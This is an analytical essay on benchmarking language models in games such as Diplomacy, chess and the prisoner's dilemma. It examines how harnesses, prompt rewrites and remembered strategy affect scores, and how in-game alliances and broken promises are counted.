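To plan, a Diplomacy player has to know the position and the possible moves, foresee where those moves lead, judge which outcome is better, and remember the plan on the next turn. The harness does some of the work in each of these steps.

| Component | What it takes over | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| List of all legal moves | Working out each unit's options | Choosing among them and combining them |
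| Shortest paths | Looking ahead across the map | Predicting who will block the way |
| Nearest enemies and centres | Spotting threats and possible targets | Deciding which ones matter |
| Relationship labels | Remembering who is friendly, and remembering to ask | Choosing the label |
| Private diary | Memory between turns | Deciding what to write down |
| Retries after invalid orders | Noticing that something is wrong | Correcting it |

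A sample prompt for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol lists the Turkish and Austrian units that could support each of its moves, so the model doesn't have to work out whom to ask for help. But the list of possible orders leaves out the support that the model's own units could give to other powers. The model has to work that out itself, so a well-chosen offer of support is better evidence of planning than a well-chosen request.

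A harness can also give the model wrong information to plan with. Another sample prompt, for an Italian army in Venice, lists Tyrolia among the nearest supply centres, although it isn't one. It also traces the path between Venice and Vienna through both Tyrolia and Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna. The sample may be a mock-up, but if live prompts contained such mistakes, a model that trusted them would try to capture a supply centre that doesn't exist, and readers of the game record would blame the model's planning.

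Even a correct list of legal moves may discourage a model from analyzing the position. In *ChessArena* (2025), language models playing chess got better results and made almost no illegal moves when they were given such a list. But they often picked a move from it without any analysis, and they often found better moves in the same positions when they had no list.

The harness supplies almost all of a language model's memory, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the software puts back in its prompt. In AI Diplomacy, the model must write a summary for its own later use after each round of negotiation, and is warned that it won't see the full messages when it writes its orders. The summary must include its goals, a rating of the other powers, and which of the agreed moves it intends to carry out. Duffy (2025), in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, explains that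 the makers added the ratings and diaries after asking themselves what people think about while playing. A model that keeps careful track of its friends is therefore following instructions that people designed for this purpose.

The error message a model gets before a retry can reveal more than the fact of an error. *LLM CHESS* (2025) varies what chess-playing models can see of the board and the legal moves, but the error message after an illegal move always contains the full position.

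Despite this help, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14% of orders in the Diplomacy benchmark, depending on the model. An attack with one support needs two valid orders. If errors are independent, a model with a 14% error rate gets both right 74% of the time, and it completes a turn with ten units without an error only 22% of the time. A model with a 6% error rate completes such a turn without an error 54% of the time. For most models the number of invalid orders rose with the number of units, but for o3 and o3-pro it hardly rose. Some of a strong model's advantage therefore comes from writing valid orders rather than from better strategy, and this part of the advantage is largest when the model already has many units.

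### Three rewrites of the prompt

Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts because the models ordered too many of their units to hold, and units can't capture anything without moving. In each new version, they urged the models more strongly to attack.

| Prompt | Main advice | Mistral-Small's hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Expand, and avoid passive holds | 58.9% |
| V1 | Support your own attacks first, then your allies' moves | 45.8% |
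| V2 | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even failed attacks tie down enemies | 40.8% |
| V3 | Holding never wins, so name the centres you will capture | 24.1% |

The last version of the prompt described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards" and included a line for the number of centres it would capture, which had to be above zero. With this prompt, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. The remaining 33.9% covered all other orders, including the support orders that make strong attacks possible.

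The baseline prompt was not neutral either. Duffy and colleagues used it for the benchmark because they wanted minimal instructions that would show how models play "out-of-the-box". But the version they print includes the advice "Expand aggressively", and elsewhere they describe it as the result of months of optimisation. If Mistral-Small had this prompt when it held with 58.9% of its units, it was already ignoring advice against holding.

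Playing as France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with the baseline prompt and 9 of 10 with V3. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the prompts made no difference and the 12 wins were split between the two groups by chance. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the 20 games belong to the baseline. The baseline gets three wins or fewer in 1,826 of them and nine or more in another 1,826. Together these make up 2.0% of the total, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.02.

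The prompts very probably helped, but ten games with each version are too few to estimate the gain precisely. The 95% Wilson interval for the win rate is 11% to 60% for the baseline and 60% to 98% for V3. Combining the two intervals by a standard method gives a range of 17 to 81 percentage points for the gain. If the baseline had won one more game, the p-value would have been 0.06.

In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had the same baseline result in a different game, the single-player card game Slay the Spire 2. Their model won 3 out of 10 runs, and 6 out of 10 after they added written strategic guides to its prompt. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so they rightly call the difference directional instead of claiming an improvement.

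V3 also shows how a prompt can replace a step of planning. Its claim that holding never wins is false as a general rule, because a unit sometimes has to stay put to protect a centre, but it is useful advice for a player that holds too often. A player reasoning from the goal of owning 18 centres should have concluded without help that it could not get there by standing still, but the authors put that conclusion in the prompt. Devstral-Small still had to choose where to attack and with which units, so the nine wins are not due only to the prompt.

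### What the ablations suggest about planning

An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one component to see what it contributes. Duffy and colleagues ran several on the prompt for writing orders, with Devstral-Small playing all seven powers in one saved phase of a game. They measured the share of orders that succeeded, not wins. Three changes raised this share, and combining all three raised it the most.

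One change added a short list of possible moves to the prompt, which already contained them in a longer form. The model played better even though the list added no information. This suggests it had trouble finding what it needed in a long prompt, which is more a problem with reading than with foresight.

Another change added an explanation of support orders and 12 examples. The success rate of support orders barely improved, though, and most of the gain came from ordinary moves. The examples may have taught the notation or encouraged the model to do something other than hold. Either way, the overall gain doesn't show that the model had learned to coordinate its units.

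The change most relevant to planning was leaving out the orders from earlier turns. Duffy and colleagues tried this after noticing that earlier orders influenced what models did next, and the success rate clearly improved. A planner should find the record of past orders useful, because it shows who has attacked whom and how far the planner's own manoeuvre has got. If a model plays better without the record, it was probably copying earlier orders. In a game record, such copying can be mistaken for patience. An army that holds in Munich for four turns may be part of a long-term defensive plan, or the model may be repeating the order it saw last time.

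Some of the gain may have come from a shorter prompt, since success rates fell as the prompt included more information, although the repeated list helped while making the prompt longer. The experiment also looked at a single phase, which is too short for a long-term plan to succeed. Leaving out the history might produce more successful orders this turn but worse play over ten years. Devstral-Small is also a small model, and stronger models may behave differently.

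### Replaying one position many times

The prompt ablations relied on controlled replay, which Duffy and colleagues call Critical State Analysis. They saved a position, ran the same phase 30 to 120 times with one thing changed, and compared the results with those from the unchanged version. They also used this method in their persuasion experiments.

Replay uses about one eightieth of the tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for) needed for the same number of full games to 1930. At that rate, 120 replays use as many tokens as one and a half full games, and Duffy and colleagues put the cost at under $10. Replay also removes a major source of noise, because every run starts from the same position. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs about half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points with 30 runs and about 9 with 120.

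This makes replay a good way to test for planning. The prompt includes the year the game will end, so a researcher could replay the same position with one year left and again with ten. A model that plans should change its orders, because an investment that pays off in five years is worthless if the game ends in one. If the orders stay the same, the model is probably not planning that far ahead, whatever its diary contains.

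The method has two main weaknesses. First, a replay stops before most of the consequences arrive, so it can show that a prompt changes a decision, but not that the new decision is better. Second, even 120 runs from one position are evidence about only that position. The second weakness matters especially when quick replays are also used to work out what to change in the prompts, as Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports they were here. A fair test of such prompts needs positions, and preferably seats, that were not used in writing them.

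### How far harnesses move scores in other games

Results in other games also depend on the harness, as they do in Diplomacy. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) gave models playing simple video games a text version of the screen, a memory module, or both. Memory mattered most in 2048, a game of merging number tiles, and the text version mattered most in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Using both modules widened the gaps between models, so the measured difference between two models depends partly on the harness. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compared ten models with and without such support in four games, and found that memory raised the average score in Candy Crush and made scores less variable.

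*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on Eurogames, which are strategy board games, in versions where players can't talk to each other. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max played Splendor, a game about buying cards that make later purchases cheaper, through two harnesses, OpenCode and Qwen Code. The starting setup, seat and opponents were matched. The model finished ahead of 33.3% of its opponents with OpenCode and 91.7% with Qwen Code.

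These percentages come from only six games with each harness. Qwen Code did better in all six matched pairs. If the harness made no difference, one harness or the other would do better in all six about 3% of the time. After correcting for their four comparisons, Zhang and colleagues get a p-value of 0.125, and they treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment. In their main tournament, which had different opponents, Qwen3.8-Max gained 21 points in Splendor from the same change of harness but lost 33 points in another game, Ark Nova.

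Harness effects can cancel out in an average. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.4% across ten games with one harness and 75.6% with another, but its scores in single games differed by up to 29 points between the two. The harness can also change which model scores higher. DeepSeek's V4-Flash beat the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash by 25 points under OpenCode and trailed it by almost 6 under Qwen Code, though the uncertainty is large enough that this reversal could be due to chance.

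*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses on tasks other than games. At the median, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, but rerunning the same model in the same harness also altered 13%. Some harnesses did help some models, but whether a harness helped or hurt depended on the model. A researcher who compares two harnesses without repeating each run can easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the harness.

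### Poor elicitation or borrowed skill

In AI research, "elicitation" means getting a model to show an ability it has. A poor result may reflect poor elicitation, as happened early in the development of *AI Diplomacy*. The first version converted every territory, unit and possible move into long lists. According to Duffy, games froze, and the models took random actions that often broke the rules. Those results alone would have suggested that language models could not play Diplomacy. Later, the makers found that aggressive prompts turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender", as Every puts it, while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without them. A test with only the basic prompts would have underrated GPT-5.

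OpenAI made a similar case about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used a deliberately simple harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, because a model that has to work out the game afresh on every turn can hardly carry out a long plan.

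On the other hand, a good result may be partly the work of whoever wrote the prompt or the software. V3's rule against holding is one example. In Cheng and colleagues' card game, a typical run involves 67 calls to the model for strategic decisions. The harness makes roughly 500 other decisions, such as which enemy to hit, by fixed rules or by a quicker call with limited context. It is therefore hard to tell from the win rate how much the model contributed.

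Having models play through harnesses built by other models can help separate the model's contribution to a score from the harness's. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models write harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and then swapped some of them. Harnesses built by Sol did not raise the scores of its sister models Terra and Luna, and Sol stayed near the bottom of the scale when it played through harnesses built by Anthropic's Sonnet. Neither a good harness nor a capable model was therefore enough by itself. The researchers did not test every combination, such as Sol playing through a harness built by Terra.

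How much an improvement shows about a model's own skill also depends on what the added component supplies. Retained reasoning and a private diary give the model its own earlier work, with no outside advice about the game, so if it then plays better, the skill most likely came from the model. A computed path or a rule against holding gives it a conclusion reached by a program or a person, so any improvement is partly due to that program or person. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore better evidence of a model's own ability than the gain from V3.

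Changing the harness can raise a model's score substantially. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between turns. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

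Press reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and says TNW had made it too. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### What to disclose and what to vary

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparably strong models. Most of their evidence comes from programming, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. They accept two ways to compare models. Researchers can use the same harness for every model, which gives a clean ranking that holds only for that harness, or test every model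 with every harness and report how often the ranking changes.

A report on Diplomacy should print the full prompts and list everything the harness computes, stores and returns to the model. It should give the number of retries, what replaces a failed order, and the rate of invalid orders before and after retries. It should also state the reasoning settings, since Astra's score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. Finally, it should say who tuned the prompts, and on which models and positions. Duffy and colleagues do much of this, and they publish their code and data as well as long appendices of prompts.

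Researchers should choose what to vary based on the claim they are testing. To show that a model plans, they should remove the components that plan for it, such as the computed paths and the advice about holding, and keep those that only return its own notes. If the model still plays well, it did more of the planning itself. To compare two models, they should run both with plain and with coached prompts. In Every's chart of 20-game results, Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the basic prompts, while o3 led overall, so testing with only one set of prompts could have produced a different winner. Running 20 games for each combination of two models and two sets of prompts would cost about $1,000 at o3's price in the benchmark. Researchers can first use replays, which cost a few dollars, to find which parts of the prompt are worth including in the full test.

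## Testing for remembered strategy

A model can still draw on advice from its training when the prompt contains none. One trained on a good article about playing France can open sensibly even with a minimal harness, and its orders will look as if it had worked them out itself.

### How strategy reaches the training data

In the Lepanto, a well-known Diplomacy opening, Italy ships an army to Tunis in the autumn of 1901 and a year later lands it in Syria, behind Turkey's lines, while Italy and Austria leave each other alone. A model that has read about the Lepanto can propose it to Austria in the spring of 1901, and the message will read like a two-year plan.

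Models can also learn strategy from examples in game records. Researchers have collected the messages people sent each other while playing Diplomacy online, as in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. Cicero's developers deliberately trained it on human games. Developers of a general-purpose model may have included such records in its training data without intending to, and outsiders usually can't check.

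The simpler games in game theory have a large academic literature. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, report that models have learned a great deal about research on the prisoner's dilemma. They noticed this when a model helped them write the code for their tournaments.

Published accounts of AI games are a newer source of strategy that models could remember. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) prints its Diplomacy prompts, including the position of every unit after the first year, and Duffy and colleagues publish their prompts, code and data. Publishing this material lets others check the results, but later models may train on it and score higher on the same harness without planning any better.

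### Moves, principles and calculations

A model can recall a specific move, such as France's usual order for the fleet in Brest in Diplomacy. It can also recall a principle, such as "never fight two neighbours at once", which applies even to positions nobody has written about. Or it can work out a move from the current position. All three can produce the same orders in an ordinary game, so a test has to change the game to tell them apart.

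| What the model does | Usual position | Same position, new names | New rule that makes the usual advice lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a move | Plays well | Plays worse | Makes the usual move and suffers for it |
| Recalls a principle | Plays well | Plays well | Follows the principle and suffers for it |
| Works out the move | Plays well | Plays well | Finds a different move |

Real models probably mix these, and a model may have read about the exception as well as the principle.

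*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows how hard it is to rule out that a model is recalling a principle. It tested language models on classic psychology experiments, including one on framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed a larger framing effect on new content than on the textbook version. If it had been repeating the published figure, the effect should have been larger on the textbook version. But the model may still have learned in general what a framing experiment is supposed to show, and answered to match.

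### Is Diplomacy hard to memorise?

Duffy and colleagues make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They call Diplomacy resistant to memorisation, but also suggest that the many wasteful hold orders in their initial experiments may have come from "a lack of training data on Diplomacy strategy".

If remembered strategy is of little use in Diplomacy, the models held their units in place for some reason other than too little reading, perhaps because they have trouble with long prompts. Good play would then be fairly strong evidence that a model worked out its moves. But if the models held because they had read too little about the game, remembered strategy matters a lot. A later model trained on more Diplomacy articles should then score higher even if it plans no better, so rising scores from one generation to the next would be hard to interpret.

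The prompt revisions support the view that what a model has read affects how it plays. A few lines of advice made the models attack far more often, and they could have learned the same advice in training. The paper's claims are compatible only if the resistance to memorization applies to whole games and not to the principles that decide many of them.

Researchers could help settle the question by training a small open model such as Devstral-Small on strategy articles and counting its hold orders before and after. If the model improved only on the ordinary map, it would have learned specific moves, but if it also improved on a map with new names, it would have learned something more general.

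### Comparing openings with the guides

The easiest test compares a model's first orders with published openings. A match is weak evidence of memory, because openings are often popular for good reason, and a player that worked out its own moves would find many of the same ones. A match on a popular but slightly bad move is stronger evidence, because a player working out its own moves would be less likely to choose it.

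*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) gives an example from the Ruy López, a standard chess opening. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 suggested a reply that lost 0.43 pawns according to the chess engine Stockfish, whereas the most familiar reply lost 0.13. GPT-5's choice, Bird's Defence, is established in opening theory, so the model more likely remembered it than calculated it.

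Researchers can also change the starting position. *Game Arena* (2026), a paper on Google's platform, describes chess games that began from 20 popular positions, each reached after one move by each side. The ranking of models did not change significantly, so a favourite first move probably didn't decide it. The models were nearly equal in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middlegame, where published lines help less. Positions this popular are still familiar to every model, though, which may be why the openings were so even.

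Another approach is to quiz the model about the game. *lmgame-Bench* asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level of *Super Mario Bros* in order. A few did moderately well, but their scores did not correlate significantly with how well they played. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked ten questions about particular situations in adventure games, and three of GPT-4o's answers showed contamination or invention. In one case, GPT-4o gave the right action in its answer but failed to carry it out when playing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of contamination and played better. A model that can describe the Lepanto opening in *Diplomacy* may therefore still be unable to carry it out, and a quiz can't show that remembered strategy produced a win.

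### New names for the same game

Renaming the places and powers on a Diplomacy map removes the cues for a remembered line of play without changing the best move. For example, Munich could become K17 and Germany the Green power, with all borders unchanged. A model that chooses its moves from the map should play almost as well as before.

Researchers already do this in smaller games. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, had models negotiate over which items to keep in a sinking balloon. They gave the items names such as A42 and C07 so that the task would not resemble textbook examples of the same packing problem. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never names the game to the model and calls the two choices blue and yellow. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mirrors a chess board or swaps the colours, then checks whether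 a model's evaluation changes as it should.

New labels can also introduce bias. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) recodes the options in rock-paper-scissors partly because models may pick "1" more often than "2" or "3". A careful test would therefore use several sets of labels and shuffle them.

Moving a game to a new setting can introduce other remembered material. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a Diplomacy-style game set in China's Warring States period, with 46 territories and 27 supply centres, in which seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play the rival states. The study was not designed to test recall, but its map rules out the standard Diplomacy openings. The model can still draw on the history of the period, and its prompts use classical Chinese texts about statecraft.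 Invented names would make it harder for the model to rely on that history.

Renaming also has a problem specific to games between models. If all seven players lose their remembered openings at once, they may all play worse while each still wins about one game in seven, so the win rate would not show the decline. Because the harness describes the board to each player separately, a researcher could avoid this by giving only one player the new names and having the software translate orders and the place names in messages.

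Controlled replay would make this test practical. If the player chooses a given order about half the time, researchers running each version 120 times could expect to detect a difference of about 18 percentage points in how often it chooses that order.

### The same payoffs with a different story

A larger change keeps the structure of a game and replaces the story around it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Typically, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

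In an early study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari asked whether a game's payoffs or its story mattered more to a model's choices, and found that GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 responded to both. This alone doesn't show that the models relied on memory, because people respond to stories too. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) cites an experiment in which people cooperated at different rates in the same game depending on whether its label suggested a community or a market.

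A new story can also change how a model interprets the task. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two prompts with the same payoffs. One names the prisoner's dilemma and offers the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other leaves out the name and asks whether to cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain". If a model defects only under the first prompt, it may have recognised the game and its textbook answer. It may equally have taken the word "exploit" in the second prompt as a sign that it should not defect.

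*GT-HarmBench* (2026) provides evidence that game-theoretic cues matter. It puts models in realistic scenarios with the structure of games like the prisoner's dilemma. Adding numerical payoffs to the scenarios moved models' choices towards the equilibrium, the outcome that neither player can improve on by changing only their own choice. On 490 prisoner's dilemmas with no story, the vast majority of models chose the equilibrium move, which is to defect. The models may have recalled the textbook answer when they saw the numbers, or the numbers may simply have made it clear what to maximise. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the payoffs or the rules so that the textbook answer is wrong.

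### The prisoner's dilemma with a random ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players can reward or punish each other in later rounds. They varied how long the game was likely to last. Most tournaments had 24 players, with two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. Every pair met in each of five phases. Strategies that scored above average could gain copies for the next phase, and weak ones could die out.

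The best-known classic strategy, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It became famous by winning tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. A model could therefore do reasonably well by remembering that friendly but firm players win.

Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and the prompt stated this chance. The table shows what a player could expect to earn against Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects. The calculation ignores the 30-round cap on matches. The cooperation rates are for the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, against all opponents.

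| Chance of ending after each round | Expected rounds | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

At 75%, players who follow the friendly advice to cooperate lose. Gemini cooperated only 2% of the time and ended with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than ever, at 96%, and died out by the third phase. Each main condition ran only once, but luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap in cooperation.

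Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this is reasoning, not memory, because random endings and opponents that are themselves language models create situations that no model can have memorised. This rules out a remembered sequence of moves. But textbooks contain the principle that cooperation fails when a game is likely to end soon, and the prompt supplied the number needed to apply it. Gemini chose the right principle for the conditions, which takes more than repeating a famous result but less than planning.

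Their second argument is that the models played differently although both were presumably trained on the same literature. This shows that the literature alone didn't determine how they played, but it doesn't show that either model reasoned, since other training could have given GPT-4o-mini a fixed habit of being agreeable.

They also cite the explanations the models wrote before each move. In one, Gemini recognized that its opponent was alternating between cooperating and defecting, and chose to defect. Gemini couldn't have learned the opponent's last seven moves from the literature, so it must have used the record of the match.

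Another explanation combines recall with calculation. In a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that it expected four rounds, which would be correct for a 25% chance. It then described Tit-for-Tat as highly effective in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, called it "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", and cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros take the mistake as a sign that the written reasoning shaped the move. If so, the miscalculation led Gemini to apply the wrong textbook advice.

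All seven tournaments used the standard payoffs. A sharper test would keep the 25% chance of ending and raise the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2.8 points. Always defecting against Grim Trigger would then earn 5 + 3 × 2.8 = 13.4 points, compared with 12 for always cooperating. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma and would look much like the standard version, but a model would have to do the calculation to find that the usual advice no longer applied.

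### Unfamiliar positions and new rules

Pleiss and colleagues tested how far models' chess depends on familiar positions. They used three sets of 500 positions: opening positions that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, positions reached by ten random moves from each side, and positions with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random. Each model suggested one move per position. The researchers measured in hundredths of a pawn how much worse that move was than the best one, and scored an illegal move as the maximum loss of 1,000.

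| Model, lowest reasoning setting | Familiar openings | After random moves | Pieces placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Random positions may be harder to play well, and Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so they put more weight on illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. A limit on answer length inflated Claude's rate of illegal moves, but the rate was still 54% when answers that hit the limit were excluded. The models may also have had trouble reading the board, which they received as a compact string of letters and numbers. In a familiar opening, a model can name a legal move without working out where the pieces are.

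GPT-5 did much better when it reasoned at a moderate level instead of a minimal one. Its average loss fell by 65% to 299 hundredths of a pawn on the random positions, and by 77% to 12 on the familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues take the smaller percentage gain on random positions as a sign that reasoning mainly helps models use what they remember. But this conclusion depends on measuring the gain as a percentage, because in hundredths of a pawn the gain was more than ten times as large on random positions.

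Changing the game itself gives mixed results. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) includes several versions of checkers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.997 on the ordinary game and 0.999 on a version with new goals, but only 0.53 on a smaller board and 0.54 on a tiny one. Smaller boards would presumably be easier, so the model may have done worse because they were less familiar, but a quirk in how the smaller versions are written could also explain the lower scores.

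*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on new games invented by a language model. Their opponents were programs that had learned the games by playing against themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won only 7 to 9% of games, while reasoning models such as o1 won 31 to 36%. These models are now old, and without results from familiar games against equally strong opponents, we can't tell how much the games' novelty lowered their win rates.

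*DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games with hidden rules, provides the strongest evidence that models can do more than recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the games without a description of the rules and 69 with a short one. It could therefore play games it had probably never seen once it knew the rules, but it was weak at discovering them itself.

The most useful test for Diplomacy would state the rules clearly and change one so that standard advice fails, and none of these tests quite does this. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reverses ordinary expectations, for instance in a workplace game where stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but players have to discover this by trial. In Diplomacy, a new rule might give a defensive strength of two to any unit that holds. Players would then need more support to take a defended centre, and the advice that holding wastes a turn would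 often be wrong. A planner should attack less and look harder for undefended centres.

### Allowing for difficulty

An altered game may be harder for everyone, so a fall in a model's results needs a human control. People who know only the rules are the best comparison, because they have no openings to forget. Suppose such beginners win 20% of their games on the ordinary map against a fixed set of opponents, and 15% on the altered one. The alteration has cost them a quarter of their wins. A model that won 40% on the ordinary map would then win about 30% if difficulty were the only problem. If it won only 20%, the other half of its fall would need another explanation, and lost familiarity would be the obvious candidate. (All these figures are invented.)

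Few studies have such a control. At least one person beat each game in *DiG-bench* on the first attempt, which shows that the games are fair but not how an average player would do. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) comes closer to the right design. Over 450 people judged 121 tic-tac-toe variants, most of them new, on how fair and how fun they would be, and models answered the same questions. About 20 people answered each question about each game, and each model answered it 20 times. This design could also work for playing the games.

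### Experts study openings too

One might object that these tests hold models to an unfair standard. Human chess experts also memorise openings, and we don't conclude from this that they can't think. Memory often supports skill, because a player who remembers the first ten moves has more time to think about later ones.

Chess players have worried about the same problem. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) recounts that the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996 starting games from one of 960 arrangements of the pieces, so that memorised openings would no longer give an advantage. He accepted that his rivals were skilled, but the usual starting position made it hard to separate skill from preparation.

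We have plenty of other evidence that human experts can cope with situations they haven't prepared for. Whether language models can is an open question, and the results so far vary with the game, the amount of reasoning and whether anyone explains the rules. A win on the ordinary Diplomacy map shows that a model can play Diplomacy, however it learned to, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a conflict unlike any it has read about. Recall may still help a model a lot in real work, much of which resembles something in the training data.

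## Reading alliances and broken promises

The stories that made Every's exhibition popular were more about loyalty and betrayal than about winning. To test such stories, researchers have to find a way to count alliances and betrayals, and each way of counting them leaves something out.

### From messages to a betrayal rate

The simplest record of an alliance is the label, from enemy to ally, that each model gives every other power after negotiating. Two powers often rate their relationship differently, so some alliances are recognized by only one side. Duffy and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated over 40% of its relationships lower than the other power did, while Llama-4-Maverick rated about 40% of its relationships higher than the other power did.

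Researchers can also define an alliance by what players do. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) studied people playing Diplomacy online. It treated two players as friends if they had supported each other's units over at least three seasons, and counted a betrayal if at least two attacks followed. This method avoids interpreting messages, but it can't show whether anyone lied.

Duffy and colleagues measured how often models broke their promises. They tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of OpenAI's gpt-4o picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence (non-aggression pacts and promises of protection), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (joint attacks) and support (backing another power's units). If there were several candidates, the researchers kept the one gpt-4o was most confident about. A second copy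 of gpt-4o then judged from France's next orders whether it had kept its promise. The betrayal rate is the share of promises France broke.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
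| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

(The two approximate totals follow from each model's rates and its mix of promises.)

"Betrayal" is a strong word for what these figures measure. The first judge is told to count "Let's" and "We should" as promises, along with "I will". A model that suggests taking Munich together and then doesn't attack that turn may therefore be counted as breaking a promise, even though it only made a suggestion. The judge is also told to count conditional promises, which a player can leave unfulfilled without breaking them if the other side didn't meet the condition.

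The method can also miss betrayals, because the second judge looks only at the next set of orders. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy pull back two armies, and offered in return to send one of its own to Tuscany. Italy complied, but France invaded in spring 1908, three sets of orders later, using the army in Tuscany to threaten Rome. Duffy and colleagues present this as a ruthless betrayal, but if the army went to Tuscany on time, their tracker would have recorded a kept promise.

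Kimi-K2's first place also depends on what it promised. Offence promises made up 48% of its promises, compared with 5% of Mistral-Small's, and every model broke most of its offence promises. If Mistral-Small had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 but broken each type as often as it actually did, its overall betrayal rate would have been about 55%, higher than Kimi-K2's.

### How far the judges agree

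To check the judging, Duffy and colleagues had gpt-4o label the same 50 messages at three temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. The three judges agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

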